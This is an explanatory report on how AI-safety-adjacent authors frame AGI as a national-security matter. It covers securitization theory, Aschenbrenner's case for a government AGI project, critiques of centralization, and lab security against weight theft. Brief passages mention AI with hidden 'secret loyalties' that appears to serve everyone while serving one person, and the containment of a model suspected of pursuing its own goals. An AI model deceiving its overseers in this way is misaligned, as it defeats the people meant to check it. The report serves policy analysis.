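# National-security framings of AGI by authors in and near the AI safety community

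## What it means to treat AGI as a security matter, and whose security

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Since 2024, several authors in and near the AI safety community (researchers and advocates who work to prevent AI from causing large-scale harm) have argued that the United States and its allies should treat AGI as a matter of national security. Their proposals include a government-run AGI project, military-grade protection of the leading labs, an allied lead over China, and threats of sabotage to deter any state from seeking dominance. Critics from the same community argue that these proposals aim to protect one nation rather than humanity, and that they make a catastrophe more likely.

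Much of the disagreement is about what "security" means. Both camps think advanced AI could endanger survival, but they disagree about whose survival comes first and what a government may do to protect it. Some of the critics draw on securitization theory, which international relations scholars use to explain how societies come to answer such questions.

### How an issue becomes a matter of security

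Security traditionally meant a state's capacity to defend itself against outside threats, mostly by military force. In the 1990s, many scholars wanted to broaden the term to cover poverty, human rights and the environment. Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, of the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, were wary of this. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), they worried that calling these issues security matters would bring in the state and its habit of escalating responses outside the law. They instead studied what happens when somebody powerful calls something a threat.

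Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization*, a chapter from 1995, treated that call as a speech act, an utterance that does something, as a bet or a promise does. An official who says "security" about some development claims a special right to use whatever means will block it. Three years later Wæver, Buzan and Jaap de Wilde built the idea into a full scheme in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. It runs as follows:

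1. A speaker with authority (the "securitizing actor") makes a claim. Usually this is a minister, a government or a member of some other elite.
2. The claim is that something faces an urgent threat to its survival.
3. That something is the "referent object". It is often the state, but it can be an industry, a religious community or the planet's climate, so long as people grant that it has a right to survive.
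4. An audience, which may be the public or other elites, accepts the claim.
5. Acceptance makes extraordinary measures legitimate, such as the use of force or the suspension of civil rights.

Until the audience agrees, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move". Securitization proper needs the agreement.

Traffic kills far more people each year than terrorists do, Critical Legal Thinking notes, but people accept road deaths as a fact of life. Terrorism has led to large-scale surveillance, suspended rights and wars since September 2001. The number of deaths does not explain this difference in response. E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook chapter, traces one case of securitization. After the attacks in Paris on 13 November 2015, President François Hollande declared that "France is at war", described the Islamic State group as a threat to the whole world, and announced border controls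 and a state of emergency. More air strikes in Syria followed. The chapter counts this as a successful securitization, though it offers little evidence that the audience consented beyond the measures themselves. Consent is the hardest part of securitization to observe, and some scholars instead describe the process as a long negotiation between many speakers and many audiences.

Buzan and his co-authors placed issues on a scale that runs from non-political, through political (the matter is on the public agenda, and ordinary rules and budgets apply), to securitized. Most issues never become securitized. On this scale, hearings and technical standards for AI are normal politics, while a secret crash programme to build AGI before a rival does would be securitized.

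Securitization theory does not settle whether a threat is real. People who use it do not deny that the Islamic State group existed or killed people, and a reader can likewise describe an essay on AGI as a securitizing move and still think its forecast correct. The theory draws attention to the harm the move can do. Wæver warned that those in power can always use the language of security to take control of an issue, and he generally preferred "desecuritization", the return of an issue to normal politics. Another concern is the older problem of the security dilemma, in which one state arms for defence, its neighbours cannot tell defence from attack and arm too, and everyone ends up less safe. Some critics of the Copenhagen School reply that certain dangers, above all climate change, are grave enough to deserve emergency treatment, and anyone who believes that AI could kill everybody can make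 the same argument.

### Objects larger than the state

It was doubtful from the start whether humanity could be a referent object. Wæver held in 1995 that "the concept of security refers to the state", and that talk of individual or international security gets whatever meaning it has from national security. The later scheme was looser, but it still predicted that most securitization would happen in the middle of the scale, among states and similar groups, because such groups readily see one another as threats, whereas a speaker who claims to defend the whole world has trouble finding an audience.

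Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, returned to the gap between that middle level and the world as a whole. They used "macrosecuritization" for securitizations above the middle level, which can frame and organise many smaller ones. The Cold War is the standard case. Jacobsen, Wæver and Gad, in *Greenland in Arctic Security*, trace how the confrontation between NATO and the Warsaw Pact reached a single community. The United States established Thule Air Base, which limited Danish sovereignty over Greenland, and the forced relocation that came with the base threatened the local Inughuit's identity and their hunters' livelihood.

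The Cold War also shows that a macrosecuritization need not be about humanity, since its referent objects were blocs and ways of life, each opposed by an enemy bloc. Two narrower terms distinguish the cases. In *national securitization*, the referent object is the nation, and the threat is usually another state. In *humanity macrosecuritization*, the referent object is all of humanity, and the threat can be a thing, such as a weapon or a technology, that endangers every state. The memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* collects the abstracts of the political scientist Nathan Sears, who proposed "existential security" as a policy framework with humankind as its object. He used "macrosecuritization failure" for cases in which a speaker identifies a threat to humanity but states do too little to remove it.

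National and existential security overlap because no nation would survive human extinction. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, makes this point about nuclear weapons, arguing that states that neglect humanity's survival also undermine their own. This overlap is one reason both sides of the AGI dispute can claim to be defending everyone.

Making "humanity" the thing to be secured also has problems, and Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, raise several in response to Sears's proposal. They argue that no body has the standing to speak for humanity, so some particular group will do it and may present its own interests as everyone's. They also distinguish threats, which are imminent and have a direct cause, from risks, which are conditions that might produce harm later, and they warn that emergency powers against risks have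 no obvious stopping point. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they read as leading towards surveillance of the whole planet. Finally, they doubt that the logic of security, which developed around sovereign states and their enemies, can be applied unchanged to the human species. These objections apply to any proposal to halt AI by emergency measures as much as to proposals to win a race.

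### The starting point in 2023

The AI safety community's best-known public statement concerned the security of humanity as a whole. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that the world should treat the danger of human extinction from AI as "a global priority", as it does pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists; the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; and AI professors from Chinese universities.

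The sentence names no nation or enemy. The danger it describes comes from AI itself, and extinction would kill Americans and Chinese alike. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said at the time that the problem "will require global action", and cited the world's cooperation in reducing the risk of nuclear war as the model. Under the Copenhagen scheme, though, the statement is an incomplete move. It has speakers with authority, a referent object and a threat to survival, but no call for a particular measure. People who agreed with every word of it later disagreed about what to do.

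Comparing AI to nuclear weapons also leaves open whether governments should share control of it or try to develop it first. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She notes that the analogy has inspired calls for both an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency and a government programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

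### The technical ideas behind the national framing

A year after the statement, former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". His case depends on a series of linked predictions about what AI will do, and most later writers use the same vocabulary, whether or not they agree with him.

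*Superintelligence* is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short, because AGI systems could do AI research themselves. An *intelligence explosion* is a fast, self-reinforcing run of progress in which AI systems improve AI. Aschenbrenner expected hundreds of millions of AGIs to make a decade's worth of algorithmic progress in a year or less, which he estimated as a gain of at least five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that events would move faster than human institutions can handle, with no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

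A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, possibly despite their nuclear weapons. A *lead*, in these debates, is the time by which one country's or company's best AI is ahead of its nearest rival's. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner illustrates the idea with the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition, 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology, destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much, since billions of automated scientists would quickly complete decades of weapons research. He also argues that the leader could disarm a nuclear power, using sensors that find hidden submarines, tiny drones that sabotage launchers, and thousands of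 interceptors for every incoming missile.

The Gulf War supports only the first half of this claim, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The second half, that a technological lead can defeat a nuclear deterrent, rests on inventions that Aschenbrenner infers from the general power of superintelligence, and he grants that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow things down. If superintelligence cannot overcome a nuclear deterrent, a country that comes second keeps its ultimate means of defence, so losing the race is much less like losing a war.

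*Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training a leading model requires enormous spending on chips and electricity, but a thief who copies the weights gets the finished model and can run as many copies as the available hardware allows. *Algorithmic secrets* are unpublished methods that let a lab get more capability from the same computing power. Aschenbrenner feared that China could steal either one, and could use stolen weights to start its own intelligence explosion. He therefore saw computer security at a few private companies as a matter of national survival.

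He still treats AI itself as a danger. He calls controlling systems much smarter than humans an unsolved technical problem, and writes that failure could easily be catastrophic. His referent object is sometimes the United States but often "the free world", a Cold War type of object that is larger than a nation and smaller than humanity.

### Who counts as "safety-adjacent"

In this report, "in and near the AI safety community" loosely describes authors who have worked on preventing extinction or loss of control from AI, or who write for and alongside people who do. The phrase refers to their background and audience, and does not imply that their proposals are safe or that the rest of the community accepts them.

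Aschenbrenner's place in the AI safety community is contestable. He belonged to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which, as Rose-Hulman's *Situational Awareness* (2024) describes it, worked on getting AI much smarter than humans to follow human intent. Axios's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) traces his roots to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. By his account, in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, this was because he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, which the company regarded as a leak. He then founded an AGI investment fund, launching it together with the essays, so he stood to profit if investors came to share his forecast. That does not make the forecast wrong, but a reader could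 fairly classify him as an investor instead.

The AI safety community is hard to define here, because a strict definition would exclude half the people in the argument and a broad one would include most of the AI industry. Dario Amodei is also a mixed case, since he signed the 2023 statement on the dangers of AI and, as head of Anthropic, builds such systems. Hendrycks, whose center published the statement, wrote a national-security strategy with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, neither of whom came from safety research.

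The main texts, in order of publication:

- **June 2024:** *Situational Awareness*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner
- **October 2024:** *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Dario Amodei
- **October 2024:** *The Hopium Wars*, by the physicist Max Tegmark
- **December 2024:** *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, from the research organisation Forethought
- **January 2025:** *The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman
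- **March 2025:** *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang
- **September 2025:** *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares
- **November 2025:** *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute
- **January 2026:** *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei

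## The case for a government-run AGI project, and the case against

In his essays of June 2024, Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, in an effort he called the Project, and he thought it should. The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* explains why he thought the United States had to stay ahead of China, and *The Project* explains why he would not leave the work to private companies.

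### The argument in steps

1. Superintelligence is militarily decisive, even against a nuclear-armed rival. If the intelligence explosion is fast, a lead of a few months could be enough.
2. China can compete. It can make adequate chips, build power stations faster than the United States, and steal what it lacks.
3. Companies cannot keep the secrets. No private firm can hold off the full effort of Chinese intelligence without help from American agencies.
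4. Companies have no legitimate claim to such power. A chief executive in sole command of superintelligence could overthrow the government.
5. Companies will not manage the danger from AI itself. They are start-ups under commercial pressure, and regulation moves too slowly for a crisis that changes every week.
6. The government will therefore take over once officials see what is at stake, and it should.

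Step 2 needed defending in 2024 because American export controls restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Aschenbrenner himself rated Chinese models as, at best, equal to those of second-tier US labs. But Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometre chips, and he estimated that Huawei's chips cost only two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. He thought electricity would be the harder constraint. A trillion-dollar computing cluster would need about 100 gigawatts, and over the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

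That left algorithms, where he thought the American advantage might soon be equivalent to having a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but theft would erase that advantage. Step 2 therefore depends heavily on step 3. If the labs kept their methods secret, he estimated, the United States would have "a reasonably comfortable lead". A reader could accept all of this and conclude only that the labs need far better security.

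Step 4 rests on a comparison with nuclear weapons. Americans would not let Elon Musk, or the board of a non-profit, command the nuclear arsenal, and Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to be a more powerful weapon. He adds that the labs' special governance structures collapsed at their first test. He presumably means OpenAI, whose non-profit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days.

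He bases step 6 on the spring of 2020, when Americans went from ignoring Covid to shutting down the country within weeks, and Congress appropriated more than 10 per cent of GDP. With AI, the shock might be a model that helps novices make bioweapons, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs. He calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", yet the same chapter describes the Project as "the only sane" option. The two claims need different evidence, since a government takeover could be likely and disastrous, or wise and politically impossible.

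### Why a lead is supposed to buy safety

Aschenbrenner thinks that controlling superhuman AI may require its developers to slow down at critical moments. For example, they might delay for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to get more assurance that the systems are safe. They could also move a large share of computing power from making AI more capable to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend.

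Only a country that is well ahead can delay for safety and keep its lead. A six-month delay would leave a country with a two-year lead still 18 months ahead, but would put a country with a two-month lead four months behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail* therefore concludes that a two-month lead leaves "no margin at all for safety". He expects that the United States, in that position, would race through its own intelligence explosion for fear of China's.

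A country can slow down for safety and keep its lead only if its rival cannot copy its work in the meantime. A rival that steals the model weights eliminates the lead immediately, so good security matters for safety as well as for military advantage. The leader must also be willing to give up part of its lead, and if a few months can decide who dominates the world, a president will hesitate to give up six. Aschenbrenner's answer is to seek a lead large enough that 18 months would remain after the delay, still far more than the "mere months" he thinks could be decisive.

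He considers a safety treaty with China "fanciful" because either side could gain so much by breaking it. The superpowers could cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building some more would have gained either side little. In a world with no warheads, a secret crash programme would let one country overpower all the others. He thinks an AI treaty would leave the world in that position.

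In his plan, the United States negotiates once it is clearly going to win. It offers its adversaries non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits, and in return they accept safety rules and stop competing. He expects them to agree because they will know they have lost. But if the United States could disarm China at will, little besides its own word would hold it to the bargain. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) writes that the project's leaders would need a way to use a decisive advantage without violence, while leaving adversaries their sovereignty and avoiding retaliation. She calls this "a very fine needle to thread" and says it may be impossible.

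### What the Project would consist of

Aschenbrenner leaves the project's legal form open. The military might employ the researchers directly, but he thinks a joint venture between the labs, the large cloud-computing companies and the government is more likely. The labs would merge, more or less voluntarily, and the Pentagon would work with the merged lab much as it works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and electricity. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Officials in a government chain of command would make the hard decisions, such as whether to delay a training run by three months when the safety tests look ambiguous and intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the weights.

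Abroad, the United States would build a close alliance with Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO countries. The precedent is the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly pooled their work on the atomic bomb and agreed not to use it without each other's consent. Other countries, including non-democracies, would be offered a deal like the one behind the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They would forgo their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on dangerous uses. In return, they would share in the benefits, and alliance members would promise not to use superintelligence to attack them.

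Companies would develop civilian products after the most dangerous period had passed, as Boeing went from military bombers to the 707 airliner. Aschenbrenner notes that this arrangement is unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction. American firms make components for nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a finished one.

### Whether a takeover is inevitable

Readers objected in 2024 that his premises would also have justified secret government projects for ordinary technologies. Electricity also spread fast, gave enormous advantages to those who had it and became essential to every army, but no government moved all its electrical engineers to a secret site. The same is true of steel, computing and the internet. Governments buy these things on the open market and keep secret only the last few steps that turn them into weapons. Anyone can get electricity and jet engines,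 but building a B-2 bomber takes particular blueprints and engineers. Nuclear weapons are unusual because governments oversee nearly the whole supply chain. If AGI is a general input that each user has to combine with its own tools and data, the Pentagon can guard its own applications without taking over the labs.

Defenders reply that frontier AI, unlike electricity, has a choke point. Training a leading model takes a huge quantity of scarce chips, much as a bomb takes enriched uranium, and a thief who copies the weights skips that step. The tools that turn a model into a useful agent cost much less, and small teams have built them in months. This reply is good and gets stronger as models do more without help. But it is an argument for guarding the weights, which a government can do without owning or merging the labs.

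Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that rising training costs will reduce the number of competitors, but that two can survive as long as the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it. American antitrust law also works against monopoly. A more serious worry is that one company could get far ahead of the rest. Regulators could limit its advantage by making it sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power. The government can get closely involved in AGI development for national security through defence contracts and partnerships.

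Aschenbrenner could answer that he predicted defence contracting, so the two positions are closer than they sound. They still differ on the merger, which Washington may have the power to force. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act, read literally, would let a president compel companies to take government contracts and control who gets computing hardware. That could effectively ban frontier training outside the project without formal nationalization, though lawyers dispute whether a president could do it without Congress or the courts.

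By December 2026 the leading labs were still separate private companies, with at most two years of his window left, but the government had become more involved with them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* traces the public debate to early 2026, when the Pentagon confronted Anthropic over military use of its AI, and describes growing oversight in the US and China that stops short of total control. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) recounts how the US government's intervention in June took two of the country's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days. Because the government can intervene in this way, it has less need to own the labs.

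Aschenbrenner's general record as a forecaster lends his prediction some weight. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes The New Yorker's list of forecasts that came true, including spending on AI infrastructure that rivals the US defence budget and models that outperform people with doctorates at intellectual tasks. His record is weaker on politics, and the Project is a political prediction. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, which checks his dated predictions, finds him more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, and notes that commercial deals and looser export controls went against the security response he expected.

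### One project or several

In what it called a rough research note, Forethought compared how centralizing AGI development and not centralizing it would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

Merging the Western labs would remove most of the pressure on them to race each other. The gain may be modest, because regulation could restrain separate companies too, and competition sometimes helps safety. Rivals examine each other's systems for faults and publish safety research to look responsible.

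A single project could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooling all Western chips should speed the project up, and a bigger lead could reduce racing by giving the United States more time to pause later. But China might respond by merging its own labs, perhaps more efficiently, or by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A single project might also be slow and bureaucratic, and lack the new ideas that competition produces. Politics could also keep the United States from using Aschenbrenner's margin for safety. Forethought argues that a government that has justified the project by the need to beat China may find it harder to pause at the crucial time, however large its lead.

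A single project would give spies fewer security systems to try to defeat and would have better access to government protection. But it would also be a more tempting target, and China might attack it sooner. If the government replaced three labs of 100 people each with one project of 1,000, the number of people a spy could recruit would more than triple. Forethought thinks the government could protect several projects, or set strict standards and let the companies pay to meet them. Aschenbrenner doubts that private companies can become secure enough, because that would require constant monitoring of staff and physical protection of data centres. Forethought concedes that its authors are not security experts and that a centralized project may be the only kind that can be secured.

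The paper's best guess is that centralization is "probably net bad", mainly because of the power it would concentrate. This conclusion is tentative, and the paper says it could be wrong if, for example, China lacks the chips to speed up in response or regulation of competing labs fails. The paper also puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. Someone who puts it at 50 per cent could accept the rest of the analysis and still prefer a single project, if having one project made a pause more likely.

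### Who would command it

When several labs compete, each has rivals who understand the technology and have a reason to expose wrongdoing. Labs also have to sell their best systems to stay in business, which spreads the benefits and the power. A single project has neither constraint. Forethought's worst case is a coup by a small group with exclusive use of the most advanced AI, possibly AI with "secret loyalties" that someone has trained to serve one person while appearing to serve everyone. Congress could require the project to share access and submit to oversight, but such rules would be easier to reverse than competition.

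Aschenbrenner replies that power will become concentrated anyway, and that constitutional government has by far the best record of handling it. He argues that the US military could already seize the country, but courts, elections, laws and generals' refusal to follow illegal orders have prevented it. He adds that nobody proposes giving companies nuclear weapons as a check on the government's.

It is a strong reply to anyone who would trust the companies, but several of those restraints depend on people who can refuse orders. Aschenbrenner observes elsewhere in the chapter that a chief executive would not need his employees' cooperation for a coup, because AI would have replaced most of them. In *The Free World Must Prevail* he warns that a dictator with robotic soldiers and police would no longer have to fear coups or popular rebellion. Both points also apply to the American government, since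 a president with an automated army would have fewer generals who could refuse. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that someone must design new checks, and complains that hardly anyone has tried.

The nuclear chain of command is a doubtful model. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, points out that an American president has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Members of Congress have tried to limit that authority, and polls suggest that most Americans are uncomfortable with it. She finds the comparison with AI useful because it highlights the danger of leaving enormous decisions to individuals, including Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Her point supports Aschenbrenner's complaint about chief executives, but it also counts against a remedy that gives the same decisions to one elected official.

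Some authors who accept the case for public control would therefore share it among governments. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would follow if the first AGI project effectively became the world's government. It argues that a public project would then be preferable to a private one, because corporate governance was not designed for political power and has not been tested with it. If a company built AGI first, its government would probably intervene anyway, hastily and without allies. The note favours a temporary coalition of democracies. It calculates that moving from one ruler to 100 million represented citizens widens representation by a factor of 100 million. Including the rest of humanity adds only about another factor of ten, though people in the excluded countries may not find this argument persuasive.

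A companion note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), models its proposal on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights and have access to kill switches for the data centres. However, half of the data centres would be on American soil, and Washington would have the most reason to disable the switches when the other founders were most likely to need them. The note acknowledges that an international project might be slower, more bureaucratic and harder to secure than an American one.

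*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also trades some security for legitimacy. It proposes a US-led allied partnership with industry, which would be less secure than a national project but more secure than a company. Other papers reject this way of framing the choice. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes calls for central control as a habit that accompanies every technological revolution. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning failed AI companies into democratically controlled national labs to serve the public interest rather than to gain an advantage over China.

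### The Manhattan Project as precedent

Aschenbrenner uses the atomic bomb project as evidence that governments respond late but then with great force. In 1939 Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt a letter, drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, about the possibility of a bomb. Officials formed a committee and did little. Enrico Fermi, whose team later achieved the first controlled chain reaction, waited months for $6,000. A British report in 1941 concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored it for months before the full effort began in December. Aschenbrenner expects governments to respond to AI just as clumsily.

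The comparison with the Manhattan Project fits less well on funding. *Are you really in a race?* puts the project's spending in its peak year at 0.4 per cent of GDP, which would be somewhat over $100 billion in today's American economy. The bomb needed the state because nobody else would pay for it, but private investors now fund AI infrastructure on the scale of the defence budget. This weakens Aschenbrenner's expectation that Congress will have to supply trillions.

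Tooze (2026), an economic historian, draws a darker conclusion from the same difference in *Against historic normalization*. He argues that private greed and risky finance drive the AI race, and he repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Stopping AI development might cause a crash. Supporters of a public project could use this as an argument for one, since a government can pause without answering to shareholders. But if a pause did cause a crash, the government would still have to answer to voters whose pensions lost value.

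Most members of Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project, and neither did the vice-president. Aschenbrenner thinks the United States should not repeat this secrecy, and suggests that the Senate confirm the AGI project's key officials. That would be an improvement, but senators would still depend on classified briefings from the people they were supposed to supervise.

Critics of a second Manhattan Project dwell most on what happened to the scientists of the first. Szilard had pressed for the project and for secrecy because he feared a German bomb. Germany had decided against a crash programme in June 1942, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), and it surrendered in May 1945, but work on the American bomb continued. *Are you really in a race?* recounts that 70 scientists signed Szilard's petition that July, asking that the United States use the bomb only if Japan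 had refused to surrender, and that President Truman make the decision personally. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki within weeks. An essay in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, argues that wartime secrecy suppressed the scientists' dissent. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026), published later by the same site, instead credits scientists with considerable influence and therefore with responsibility. Szilard's career supports both readings. He did much to get the project started but had very little influence over how it ended, which should worry any AI researcher who hopes to join the Project and restrain it from inside.

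A defender of a government project can say that researchers at private labs have no veto either, and that elected leaders, not physicists, should decide how a country fights a war. This defense is weaker if the main danger is an AI that its developers cannot control, a danger the atomic bomb did not pose. In that case, the technical staff will see the warning signs first, and the project loses its best protection if its leaders stop listening to them.

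Gibbons also finds the analogy limited because a nuclear weapon does its harm directly, whereas much of the harm from AI would come later, when people misuse a model that a company has released to the public. Nuclear history has no comparable release. She wants policy to give the government time and space to deal with the threats. Aschenbrenner would say that a government gets that time by having a lead.

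### Making a centralized project safer

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether centralization is likely or desirable, and asks how to reduce the damage if it happens. Drawing on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, she proposes seven features:

- **Escalation of information:** technical teams report every quarter, whenever effective computing power grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows a capability on a danger list. Staff get protected channels for dissent.
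- **Pause protocols:** both technical staff and leaders can call an emergency halt, and work passes each checkpoint only with a positive case that it is safe.
- **A board with binding authority:** Congress gives technical experts the legal power to block the training of new models.
- **Audit and risk monitoring:** a team separate from the people managing the risks estimates the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint.
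- **A geopolitics division:** specialists track rival projects and prepare for crises, including weight theft and an attempt by insiders to seize power.
- **A verification project:** engineers develop ways to check compliance with a possible international agreement, for example through controls in the chips.
- **A plan for automated research:** the board sets limits on how far AI may speed up the development of more AI.

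Several of these address the problem Szilard ran into. A representative would argue a dissenter's case anonymously, and the process would have to resolve the complaint as well as record it. For emergencies, she borrows from CRITIC, a system American agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president to urgent threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

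Fast warnings help only if the leaders are prepared to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse asks them to keep open the option of abandoning the quick pursuit of AGI, which would be hard for people whose government hired them to win. Forethought asks what would stop any centralized project from ignoring its checks once it has enormous power, and that question applies here too. Hastings-Woodhouse's board is the best answer among the seven because it would have the force of law. Congress would have to create it at the outset, while the project still needed congressional funding.

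## Guarding AI labs against state espionage

Aschenbrenner wanted the labs to protect their work without waiting for a government project. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that American companies said they were building AGI within the decade but guarded it like ordinary office software. By his account, thousands of people had access to the most important research, the labs hardly vetted anyone, and staff gossiped about new methods at parties in San Francisco. He thought fixing this might be the most important task of the day, for safety as well as for competition with China.

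### Weights and secrets

A spy could steal the finished model or the knowledge of how to make it.

A finished model is a file of weights, which is cheap to use once stolen. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the non-profit research organisation RAND, put the cost of running a leading model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief would also need chips and the model's basic design, though it might be possible to work out the design from the file. Aschenbrenner worried most about the theft of an AI that could do AI research, just before an intelligence explosion.

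Algorithmic secrets include more efficient designs, better ways of preparing data and whole training recipes. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a stolen method can improve every model a rival builds afterwards, unlike stolen weights, which give it one model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and makes it far more usable. A rival that had obtained this technique before its inventors published it would have benefited with each new model, provided it had the chips, data and engineers to apply the technique.

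Aschenbrenner thought the labs' research secrets needed protection years before their model weights did. The weights of OpenAI's GPT-4 would soon be obsolete, and the weights of an AGI did not exist yet, but the labs were already developing the methods that would produce one. He expected progress from existing methods to stall as the supply of internet text ran out, and saw the labs looking for a successor in reinforcement learning and artificially generated data. A country without the new methods could not make progress, however many chips it had. In June 2024 he predicted that the labs would irreversibly leak the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months. He thought work on protecting weights also had to start soon, because redesigning chips and data centres would take years.

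Aschenbrenner supported this with a story from 1940. Enrico Fermi had measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and found that it could serve in a reactor. Leo Szilard begged him not to publish, and Fermi lost his temper but eventually agreed. A few months later the German physicist Walther Bothe made the same measurement, got it wrong, and had no published figure to check against. The German project turned to heavy water instead, which Aschenbrenner thinks doomed it. The story shows that a secret as small as one measurement can be valuable, though this one probably mattered less than he suggests, since Germany also decided against a crash programme in 1942.

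### What three years of secrets are worth

Aschenbrenner measured progress in algorithms by its effect on computing power. If a new method gets the same result from a tenth of the computing, it is worth one order of magnitude. He put the trend at about half an order of magnitude a year, so over three years:

0.5 × 3 = 1.5 orders of magnitude, and 10^1.5 ≈ 32

A lab with three years of new methods could therefore do with one chip what a lab without them would need 32 chips for. He thought American export controls had raised the cost of computing for Chinese labs perhaps threefold. One year of leaked progress, a gain of about 3.2 times, would cancel the effect of the controls, and three years would outweigh it ten times over.

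His growth rate is well supported. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. That is a reduction by a factor of 2.8 a year, or about 23 over three years.

The comparison with export controls is weaker because it assumes that Chinese labs would make no progress without stealing. If they discovered half of the gains themselves, counted in orders of magnitude, theft would be worth a factor of 5.6, still more than the export controls. If they discovered more than about two-thirds, theft would be worth less than the controls.

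In early 2025, well within Aschenbrenner's window, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that R1 and its predecessor V3 matched leading American models on several tests with about a tenth of the computing power, partly because of DeepSeek's own innovations. They also give the idea of a reasoning model as an example of a secret that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. Secrecy could not have protected that idea for long, though it might protect subtler techniques that can't be detected from a model's behaviour.

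### Safety reasons and national reasons

Aschenbrenner wants to guard the labs partly to keep superintelligence from the Chinese Communist Party. He also gives three safety reasons. Good security preserves the lead that would give the United States time for caution. It keeps dangerous models away from terrorists and rogue states, who would ignore the developer's safeguards. It also helps contain the AI, since a lab that suspects a model of pursuing its own goals would want to test it on a computer cluster with no outside connection.

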